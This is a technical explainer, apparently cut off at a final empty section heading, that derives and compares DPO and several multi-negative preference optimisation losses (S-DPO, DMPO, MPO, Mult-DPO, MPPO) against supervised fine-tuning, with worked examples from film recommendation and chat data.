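# Preference optimisation with several rejected samples compared with supervised fine-tuning of language models

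## Supervised fine-tuning, rejected samples and pairwise preference optimisation

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. After pre-training one on a large body of general writing, developers usually adapt it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the answers in a set of good examples by training the model to predict them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many developers then add a second stage, preference optimisation, which uses data that also mark some answers as worse than others and lowers the probability of the worse answers relative to the good ones. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares one good answer with one bad one, and several newer losses compare one good answer with many bad ones at once. Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends partly on how much SFT has already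 changed the probability of the bad answers.

### How a model scores a whole answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

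$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the parameters that training adjusts. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The SFT loss is the negative of that sum for the good answer, $y_w$, averaged over the training examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,\,y_{w,<t})$$

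In an example from *LLaRA* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a prompt lists the films a user has watched (Titanic, Roman Holiday, Gone with the Wind) and a set of candidate titles, and the model must predict which candidate the user will watch next. The correct answer is Waterloo Bridge, and the wrong candidates include The Wizard of Oz, Braveheart and Batman & Robin. SFT on this example raises the probability of each token in "Waterloo Bridge", given the tokens before it.

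### What SFT leaves unused

The prompt lists the wrong titles among the candidates, but the SFT loss never computes how likely the model is to reply with one of them. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) made this omission the main argument for their own loss, S-DPO, in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. Later work on recommenders repeats the criticism. According to *DynamicPO* (2026), SFT fails to use negative feedback, and *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) adds that SFT can blur the distinction between what a user likes and dislikes.

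The complaint is fair but easy to overstate. Softmax probabilities add up to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the rest. The derivative of the SFT loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's current probability, minus one if it is the correct token. A training step therefore pushes down the logit of every alternative in proportion to its current probability. In the film example, the step on the first token of "Waterloo Bridge" lowers the probability of the tokens that open the other three titles, and so of the titles themselves. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) states that the SFT loss gives "no direct penalty" to the other tokens; the penalty they receive is indirect and comes through the softmax.

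SFT doesn't teach the model which alternatives are bad. It lowers the probability of an equally good answer in the same way as that of a poor one, and it trains predictions only at positions along the good answer. The example above therefore doesn't teach the model whether "Wizard" should follow "The". This may matter little for short titles that differ from the first token onwards. It matters more for long chat answers, because a good and a bad reply to the same question can share most of their vocabulary and phrasing, and an update that makes one more likely can also make the other more likely.

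Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the better answers in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. The log-probabilities of the better and worse answers rose together during training, and the worse answers sometimes became more likely than the better ones. The model had not yet learned the form of a dialogue, and learning it probably explains much of the joint rise. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about a model that has already had a full round of supervised fine-tuning.

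Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took a model that had already been fine-tuned with SFT on summaries of forum posts and trained it further on the preferred summaries alone. This extra SFT brought no significant improvement. When they trained the same starting model with DPO instead, a judge preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time.

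### Where rejected samples come from

The preferred answer, also called positive or chosen, is the one that training should make more likely. A rejected sample, or negative, is an answer to the same prompt marked as worse. K is the number of rejected samples compared with one preferred answer. The group size is the total number of preferred and rejected answers to a prompt.

A recommender can get rejected samples easily. The version of the MovieLens dataset that Chen and colleagues used has 1,682 films, so for each film a user watched, there are well over a thousand that the user did not choose at that point. They draw the rejected samples from these at random. The "rejected" label is weak, because the user may never have heard of an unchosen film, or may have watched and enjoyed it a week later.

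Shopify's product search system instead uses a judge to score candidate products for each query (*Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify*, 2026). Products that score above a threshold become SFT targets, weighted by their scores, and low-scoring products serve as the rejected samples in a DPO loss. A query with good candidates but no bad ones is still used for SFT.

Chat and mathematics have no catalogue of answers, so the answers must be generated. In the original DPO recipe, people choose between two answers sampled from the SFT model for each prompt. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) instead sampled answers from several models and scored them with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people like. For their smaller models, they kept the eight best and eight worst answers to each prompt, then discarded the scores, so training treated the eight best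 alike and the eight worst alike. For mathematics, they sampled answers from the model being trained and used an answer key to mark them right or wrong.

Pairwise training makes poor use of multiple preferred and rejected answers. Eight of each allow 64 different pairs, but Leng and colleagues note that the usual practice is to select one pair and discard the other fourteen answers.

### From a preference to the DPO loss

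DPO starts from a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is 2 higher than the other's has a chance of about 88%.

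Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fitted a reward model to people's choices with this formula, and then trained the language model to earn a high reward without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

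The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model $\pi_\theta$ has moved from it, as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the trained model produces. The temperature parameter β controls how strongly this divergence is penalised, and is different from the sampling temperature, which controls randomness when a model generates text. The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, and because the trained model may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

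This objective has an exact solution, if one lets the probability of each answer vary freely. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution that reweights the reference model by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

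The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when its two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. For example, with β = 1, if one film's reward is 0.69 higher than another's, its odds against the other film are twice as high under $\pi^*$ as under the reference model.

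Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible answer. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\Big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable model in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and asking for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most likely, yields the loss:

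$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward of an answer, which is the reward without its $\beta\log Z(x)$ term. It is positive when the trained model gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, any reward function can be put in this form by subtracting an amount that is the same for all answers to a prompt.

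A gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, scaling both terms by β and by $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The sigmoid weight is large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks towards zero as the preferred answer's reward rises further above the rejected one's. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model could degenerate.

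In this film example, the "answers" are titles. The probabilities below are made up, with β = 1 and 5% of the probability left for any other text.

| Title | Reference model | After some training | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterloo Bridge (correct) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| The Wizard of Oz | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.29 |
| Braveheart | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.29 |
| Batman & Robin | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

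At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and a weight of one half. This applies both to The Wizard of Oz, which the model wrongly ranks first, and to Batman & Robin, which it already gives a low probability. After some training, the pair with The Wizard of Oz has a loss of 0.41 and a weight of 0.33, while the pair with Batman & Robin has a loss of 0.51 and a weight of 0.40. The update now pushes harder against Batman & Robin, the less dangerous mistake, because the DPO loss measures movement away from the reference model and doesn't depend on which title the model would actually name. A single random draw could also leave The Wizard of Oz out of the comparison, whereas losses with K rejected samples put all three wrong titles into one term.

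DPO needs little beyond the preference data and the SFT model, which serves as both the starting point and the reference. When no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training one by SFT on the preferred answers. They did this for their dialogue experiments so that the recorded answers would not be out of distribution for the reference model.

### Naming an item and answering an open question

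Recommendation studies usually test whether the model can pick the item a user chose next from a list. Experimenters draw the other items on the list, typically 19, at random from those the user had not interacted with, so random guessing succeeds 5% of the time. Hit ratio at 1 (HR@1) is the share of test cases in which the model names the correct item. Because a language model replies in free text, it may produce nonsense or a title that is not on the list. Liao and colleagues therefore also report the valid ratio, which is the share of outputs that name an item on the list.

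Papers differ in how they treat invalid outputs when computing HR@1. Chiu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Projection for Mitigating Modality Bias in LLM-Based Sequential Recommendation*, divide the number of correct answers by the number of valid outputs. If a model gives 90 valid outputs on 100 test cases and gets 45 right, its HR@1 is 0.50 by their definition and 0.45 if invalid outputs count as misses.

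The gap can be much larger for a model without task-specific training. *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation* (2026) also counts only valid outputs, and reports an HR@1 of 0.384 on MovieLens for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, close to the 0.393 of BERT4Rec, a conventional recommender. But only 62% of GPT-5.4's outputs were valid, and multiplying the two figures gives 0.240.

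Chiu and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues as a model for their metrics, but Chen and colleagues seem to have calculated HR@1 over all outputs rather than only the valid ones. For S-DPO on MovieLens, they report an HR@1 of 0.5263 and a valid ratio of 0.9895. These match 50/95 and 94/95 to four decimal places, and no whole number of hits among 94 valid outputs gives 0.5263. If the test set does have 95 cases, each hit changes HR@1 by about one percentage point, so a difference of two or three points between two losses amounts to only about two or three cases.

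Chat and mathematics need other tests because the model must write its own answer. An answer key is enough for problems with a definite solution, such as those in the mathematics benchmarks that Leng and colleagues use. Otherwise a judge, usually another language model, compares or grades the answers. Rafailov and colleagues report a win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 picks the model's answer over a reference answer. Hong and colleagues use AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and MT-Bench, where it grades conversations of several turns.

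A judge's verdict can depend on the wording of the question. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO with summaries from PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. People preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them only 47% of the time when the prompt asked which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when it also asked which was more concise. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, which reversed the result. On individual pairs, GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, roughly two-thirds of the time.

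## Loss functions for several rejected samples

DPO compares the preferred answer with one rejected sample at a time. Several other losses can use all K rejected samples for a prompt at once. They differ in the data they need and in which rejected samples they push down hardest, but most keep DPO's implicit reward. Below, $\hat r_w$ is the implicit reward of the preferred answer, and $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_K$ are the implicit rewards of the rejected samples $y_1,\dots,y_K$ for the same prompt.

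### Deriving S-DPO

S-DPO (softmax DPO) replaces the Bradley-Terry model, which covers choices between two answers, with the Plackett-Luce model, which gives a probability to every possible ranking of a list. Each answer has a weight $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its hidden reward. The model fills a ranking from the top. An answer takes first place with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. It then leaves the list, and the remaining answers compete for second place in the same way. For $n=K+1$ answers and a ranking $\tau$, where $\tau(j)$ is the answer in place $j$, the probability is

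$$p(\tau\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\,r(x,y_{\tau(j)})}}{\sum_{l=j}^{n}e^{\,r(x,y_{\tau(l)})}}$$

Suppose Waterloo Bridge has weight 3, The Wizard of Oz weight 2 and Braveheart weight 1. The probability of ranking them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. If Braveheart comes second and The Wizard of Oz third, the probability is 3/6 × 1/3 = 1/6.

A recommender's data do not contain a full ranking. They record only that the user chose one film, so the loss needs the probability that this film comes first, whatever the order below it. Chen and colleagues obtain it by adding up the probabilities of all the rankings that start with the preferred answer. These K! rankings share the same first factor. Their remaining factors form a Plackett-Luce model over the rejected samples alone, whose probabilities add up to one. Only the first factor is left:

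$$p(y_w\text{ first}\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y_w)}}{e^{\,r(x,y_w)}+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{\,r(x,y_i)}}$$

In the film example, the two rankings that start with Waterloo Bridge have a combined probability of 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, which equals the film's share of the total weight, 3/6.

The next step is the substitution that produced DPO. Each hidden reward equals the implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, so every term above and below the line contains the same factor $Z(x)^\beta$, which cancels. Dividing both by $e^{\hat r_w}$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss:

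$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\,\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{\,\hat r_i-\hat r_w}\Big)=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{\,\hat r_i-\hat r_w}\Big)$$

Chen and colleagues use the second form. At K = 1 the sum has one term, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the loss reduces to the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_1)$. In their paper's ranking formulas, K counts all the titles, including the preferred one, but in its experiments K counts only the rejected ones.

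S-DPO therefore needs one preferred answer and K rejected samples per prompt, but no scores and no ranking of the rejected samples. It amounts to training a classifier to pick the preferred answer out of K + 1 candidates. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO is a two-way classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, and that its ranking version fits the same scheme. S-DPO's classifier scores each answer by its implicit reward rather than by the probability that the model would produce it, which affects which rejected samples S-DPO treats as difficult.

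### How S-DPO divides its push

The gradient of the S-DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big)\Big]$$

$$w=\frac{\sum_{i}e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_w}+\sum_{i}e^{\hat r_i}},\qquad s_i=\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{\hat r_j}}$$

The outer weight $w$ scales the whole update. It is close to one when the rejected samples have much higher implicit rewards than the preferred answer, and close to zero when they all have much lower ones. The shares $s_i$ are a softmax over the implicit rewards of the rejected samples. They add up to one, so the rejected samples together have the same weight in the update as the preferred answer, with the opposite sign. The rejected sample with the highest implicit reward gets the largest share.

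Chen and colleagues present this weighting as automatic mining of hard negatives, the rejected samples that the model does not yet clearly separate from the preferred answer. They say that the recommender is more likely to output a title with a relatively high implicit reward, but this doesn't follow, because the implicit reward measures movement away from the reference model, as it does in DPO. At the first step of training, the model still matches the reference, so every share is 1/K, and a wrong title that the SFT model would name 40% of the time gets the same weight as one that it would name 5% of the time.

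Later in training, S-DPO can even push hardest against the rejected sample that the model is least likely to produce, as DPO does in the film table of the previous section. The S-DPO shares for that table are 0.30 for The Wizard of Oz, 0.30 for Braveheart and 0.40 for Batman & Robin, the title that the model is least likely to name. The softmax gives the largest share to the rejected sample on which training has made the least progress. That is useful when progress is uneven, but it doesn't identify the mistakes that the SFT model was already prone to make. A developer who wants to concentrate on those has to select them when building the dataset.

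The temperature parameter β controls how unequal the shares are. Because $e^{\hat r_i}$ equals the probability ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power β, a rejected sample whose ratio is twice another's gets twice the share at β = 1, but only 1.07 times the share at β = 0.1 and 32 times the share at β = 5. Longer answers can also make the shares more unequal. The implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for each token, so rewards can differ much more between chat answers of several hundred tokens than between film titles, and one rejected answer may then take almost the whole push. Leng and colleagues divide each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length, mainly to reduce length bias, but this also makes the shares more even.

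The distinction between implicit reward and probability also weakens one of the theoretical arguments for S-DPO. Conventional recommenders give each user and item a preference score. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) trains these scores on pairs of items, with a loss of the same form as DPO's. The sampled softmax loss trains them on one chosen item and many others, and has the same form as S-DPO's loss. Chen and colleagues reason that, since the softmax loss works better than BPR when there are many negatives, S-DPO should suit recommendation better than DPO. They note that the implicit reward is a true preference score when the reference model knows nothing about recommendation and treats the titles roughly alike. But their reference model has already had up to five epochs of SFT on recommendation data. In a conventional recommender the softmax weights follow the scores that rank the items,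 whereas in S-DPO they follow the changes in probability since SFT. The analogy is a reason to try S-DPO, but experiments have to show whether it works better than DPO.

### Full rankings and separate pairs

DPO's original derivation also covers complete rankings. If the data order all $n$ answers to a prompt, the Plackett-Luce formula applies directly, with no need to sum over unknown orders, and the loss is

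$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\log\Big(1+\sum_{l=j+1}^{n}e^{\,\hat r_{\tau(l)}-\hat r_{\tau(j)}}\Big)$$

The loss for a full ranking is a sum of S-DPO losses, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. The first term compares the best answer with all the others, the next compares the second-best answer with all those below it, and so on down to the last pair. For an answer in the middle of the ranking, the terms for higher-ranked answers push its probability down and its own term pushes it up.

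The full-ranking loss needs a reliable ranking of all the answers. Chat datasets can supply one if a judge scores each answer, although small differences in score may be mostly noise. Recommendation datasets usually can't, because they don't record which of two unwatched films the user would have liked less. S-DPO avoids the need for a full ranking by summing over all possible orders of the rejected samples.

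All-pairs DPO needs the same data as S-DPO but keeps the comparisons separate. It applies the DPO loss to the preferred answer and each rejected sample in turn, then averages the results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_i)$$

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}=-\frac{\beta}{K}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_w)\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big)$$

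In all-pairs DPO, the weight on each rejected sample depends on the gap between its implicit reward and that of the preferred answer, not on the other rejected samples. Samples with higher implicit rewards get more weight, so all-pairs DPO also emphasises hard negatives, but less strongly than S-DPO does. The weight of a pair can never exceed one, so two badly misranked samples with implicit rewards 5 and 8 above that of the preferred answer get almost the same weight. S-DPO gives the second about twenty times the weight of the first.

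If several answers are preferred, all-pairs DPO averages the loss over every pair of a preferred and a rejected answer. Leng and colleagues include this version in their comparison of losses for groups of answers.

### DMPO and the average rejected sample

Direct multi-preference optimisation (DMPO) averages the implicit rewards of the rejected samples first, and then makes a single comparison. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking*, define the loss as

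$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_w-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat r_i\Big)$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i}\hat r_i-\hat r_w\Big)\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big)\Big]$$

Every rejected sample gets an equal weight of 1/K throughout training. Bai and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes learning from the rejected samples more diverse and uniform. They motivate the average by analogy with BPR and with contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell one positive example from sampled negatives. They don't derive it from a model of how people choose among several answers.

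DMPO needs one preferred answer and K rejected samples, which again need no order. In their recommendation experiments, Bai and colleagues build these from film ratings. Films the user rated above 3 out of 5 are positive, and the rest are negative. A rating of 3 or below is firmer evidence of dislike than a random draw from films the user never chose. The prompt gives the user's history and asks the model to order two films by how likely the user is to watch them. The preferred answer puts the liked film first, and the rejected sample reverses the order. Each further rejected sample pairs the liked film with a different disliked one. Their formula gives each rejected sample its own prompt, whereas the version above uses one shared prompt because $Z(x)$ cancels only when the prompt is the same.

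### A worked example

For example, a preferred answer might have an implicit reward of 0.5, and three rejected samples might have implicit rewards of 1.0, 0.0 and −2.0. Relative to the reference model, training would so far have favoured the first rejected sample over the preferred answer. The other two rejected samples would be behind the preferred answer by 0.5 and 2.5.

For S-DPO, the sum of exponentials inside the logarithm is $e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5}+e^{-2.5}=2.337$, so the loss is $\ln(1+2.337)=1.205$ and the outer weight is $2.337/3.337=0.700$. For DMPO, the average rejected reward is −0.333, so the gap is 0.833 and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-0.833})=0.361$. For all-pairs DPO, the pairwise losses are 0.974, 0.474 and 0.079, with a mean of 0.509. In the table, the outer weight is the total push on the preferred answer before multiplication by β, and the shares are the fractions of the opposite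 push that fall on each rejected answer.

| Loss function | Loss | Outer weight | Share of sample at 1.0 | Share of sample at 0.0 | Share of sample at −2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DPO | 1.205 | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| All-pairs DPO | 0.509 | 0.359 | 0.579 | 0.351 | 0.071 |
| DMPO | 0.361 | 0.303 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

DMPO's loss is about half its value at the start of training, even though one rejected sample outranks the preferred answer, because the sample at −2.0 pulls the rejected average down. Multiplying the outer weight by a sample's share gives the strength with which each loss pushes that sample down. For the sample at 1.0, this is 0.494 under S-DPO, nearly five times DMPO's 0.101. For the sample at −2.0, which already ranks well below the preferred answer, DMPO pushes about four times as hard as S-DPO.

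DMPO's loss can also keep falling when training only lowers the reward of a rejected sample that is already easy to distinguish from the chosen one. If only the last reward changes, from −2.0 to −5.0, the DMPO loss drops from 0.361 to 0.148, while the S-DPO loss drops only from 1.205 to 1.182 and the all-pairs loss from 0.509 to 0.484. This weakness should matter more as K grows, because a large random set of rejected samples will usually contain many easy ones. Consistent with this, *DynamicPO* reports that DMPO's accuracy falls beyond a certain K, while S-DPO is more robust.

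The DMPO loss is never larger than the all-pairs loss, which is never larger than the S-DPO loss. The curve $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so its value at the average gap (DMPO) cannot exceed the average of its values at the separate gaps (all-pairs). The S-DPO loss is at least the loss of the hardest pair, here 0.974, which is itself at least the all-pairs average. It is at most the sum of all the pair losses, here 1.527. Developers therefore cannot use a lower DMPO loss on the same data to judge which method has trained the better model.

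The full-ranking loss also depends on how the data rank the rejected samples. In this example, it is 1.681 if they are ranked in the order of their current rewards (1.0, 0.0, −2.0) and 5.867 if that order is reversed. If the reversed order were arbitrary, as it would be for randomly drawn films, most of the 5.867 would come from an ordering that carries no information.

### Several preferred answers

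Multi-preference optimisation (MPO) compares a set of preferred answers $P$ with a set of rejected ones $N$. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, imagine drawing a single answer from the combined pool, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, and train the model to make it likely that the draw comes from the preferred set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{i\in P}e^{\hat r_i}+\sum_{j\in N}e^{\hat r_j}}$$

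With one preferred answer this is S-DPO, and with one of each it is DPO. The gradient has the same structure as before, with a second softmax for the preferred answers:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\Big(\sum_{i\in P}a_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\sum_{j\in N}s_j\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\Big)\Big]$$

The outer weight $w$ is the rejected set's share of the total, $s_j$ is the softmax over the rejected set, and $a_i$ is the softmax over the preferred set. The drawback of the second softmax is that the preferred answer that already scores highest gets the largest push upwards, while lower-scoring ones get little. One preferred answer with a very high score is enough to make the loss small, even if another preferred answer ranks below every rejected one.

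MPO requires only the division into two sets. In their chat experiments, Gupta and colleagues make this division with a reward model, for instance by generating five answers to a prompt and taking the top two and the bottom two. They also propose a weighted version, W-MPO, which splits the answers at their mean score and gives more influence to those far from the mean. The paper gives two different formulas for this weighting. The one in the main text takes the absolute distance of each answer's score from the mean, multiplies it by $\alpha_w$ and adds the result to the answer's $\hat r$, so a very bad answer counts for more in the loss. The one in the appendix uses the signed distance instead, so a very bad answer counts for less. For a rejected answer two points below the mean and $\alpha_w=1$, the first formula multiplies the answer's weight by 7.4 and the second by 0.14. The stated aim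 is to emphasise outliers at both ends, and only the first formula does that for rejected answers.

A loss that requires every preferred answer to beat every rejected one is harder to compute. The Plackett-Luce model gives a probability for this event, but the data don't say in which order the preferred answers should come, so the formula has to sum over all the possible orders. With $k$ preferred answers there are $k!$ of them. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, replace this sum with a simpler event: in $k$ independent draws from the pool, each preferred answer comes up exactly once and no rejected answer comes up at all. Apart from a constant, the loss is

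$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mult-DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{i\in P}\hat r_i+k\log\sum_{m\in P\cup N}e^{\hat r_m}\Big]$$

Zhu and colleagues prove that this loss is never smaller than the exact Plackett-Luce loss, and that the two are equal when $k=1$, where both reduce to S-DPO. The difference is at most $(k-1)\log(1+A/B)$, where $A$ is the sum of the weights $e^{\hat r}$ over the preferred answers and $B$ is the same sum over the rejected ones. They note that harder or more numerous rejected samples raise $B$, which tightens the bound. It also follows that the bound loosens as training succeeds, because successful training raises $A$ relative to $B$.

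The derivative of the Mult-DPO loss with respect to a preferred answer's implicit reward is $k\,q_i-1$, where $q_i$ is that answer's share of the weight of the whole pool. For a rejected answer it is $k\,q_j$. The loss therefore pushes down any preferred answer whose share is more than $1/k$. The table shows the push that each loss applies when two preferred answers have implicit rewards of 2 and 0 and a single rejected answer has −2, so that both preferred answers are already well ahead. Positive numbers are upward pushes. The table includes the softmax variant that Leng and colleagues use, which averages the S-DPO losses of each preferred answer against all the rejected ones.

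| Loss function | Preferred answer at 2 | Preferred answer at 0 | Rejected answer at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | 0.014 | 0.002 | −0.016 |
| Averaged S-DPO | 0.009 | 0.060 | −0.069 |
| Mult-DPO | −0.734 | 0.765 | −0.032 |

MPO mostly raises the score of the preferred answer that is already ahead, while averaged S-DPO mostly raises the one closer to the rejected answer. Mult-DPO mainly pushes the two preferred answers towards equal scores, although the data contain no evidence that they are equally good. The exact Plackett-Luce loss for this case is 0.129, while the Mult-DPO loss, including its constant, is 1.593. Zhu and colleagues designed Mult-DPO for recommenders, where a user's record often contains several liked items, and also extended it to data with more than two levels of preference, such as star ratings.

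### MPPO and losses without a reference model

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MPPO*, drop the reference model. Their reward for an answer is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

They try several losses built on this reward for chat models. The one that worked best in their tests, which they call Pair-MNM, merges all the comparisons into one:

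$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(K\,p(y_w)-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(y_i)\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is K times the gap between the preferred answer's reward and the average reward of the rejected ones. MPPO therefore resembles DMPO, with two changes: a different reward and a multiplier that grows with K. Its gradient, however, does not treat the rejected samples equally:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[v\Big(\frac{K\,p(y_w)}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{p(y_i)}{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big)\Big]$$

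with $v=\sigma\big(\sum_i p(y_i)-K\,p(y_w)\big)$. The push on each answer is proportional to its current probability per token, so MPPO does respond to what the model is likely to write, from the first step onwards. In the film example, the SFT model gives The Wizard of Oz a probability of 0.40 and Batman & Robin 0.05. If both titles were three tokens long, MPPO would push against The Wizard of Oz twice as hard, while S-DPO would start by pushing against both equally. The same factor applies to the preferred answer, so one that the model finds very unlikely gets only a weak push upwards.

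The loss has no β, which Xie and colleagues count as a benefit because only the learning rate needs tuning, but its scale is still fixed. Since each $p$ lies between 0 and 1, the expression inside the sigmoid stays between −K and K. With K = 3, the weight $v$ stays between 0.05 and 0.95. In a variant that sums separate comparisons of $p(y_w)$ with each $p(y_i)$, the weight of each comparison stays between 0.27 and 0.73, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly keeps more than a quarter of the maximum weight. This may help explain why the merged version did better, though Xie and colleagues attribute its advantage to considering all the rejected answers together. The merged version also becomes sharper as K rises, so changing K changes both the number of comparisons and the effective temperature of the loss.

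The data for these experiments come from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset with four answers from different models to each of about 64,000 instructions, scored by GPT-4. The highest-scoring answer is the preferred one and the other three are rejected samples. MPPO in this form uses the scores only to find the best answer, so it could be trained on data that identify only that answer. Some of the other variants, including one that applies the full-ranking loss to $p$, need a score for every answer. MPPO's loss also lacks the implicit pull towards a reference model that β controls in the other methods. This saves memory but removes one of the safeguards against drifting away from the SFT model.

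### Why loss curves for different K are not comparable

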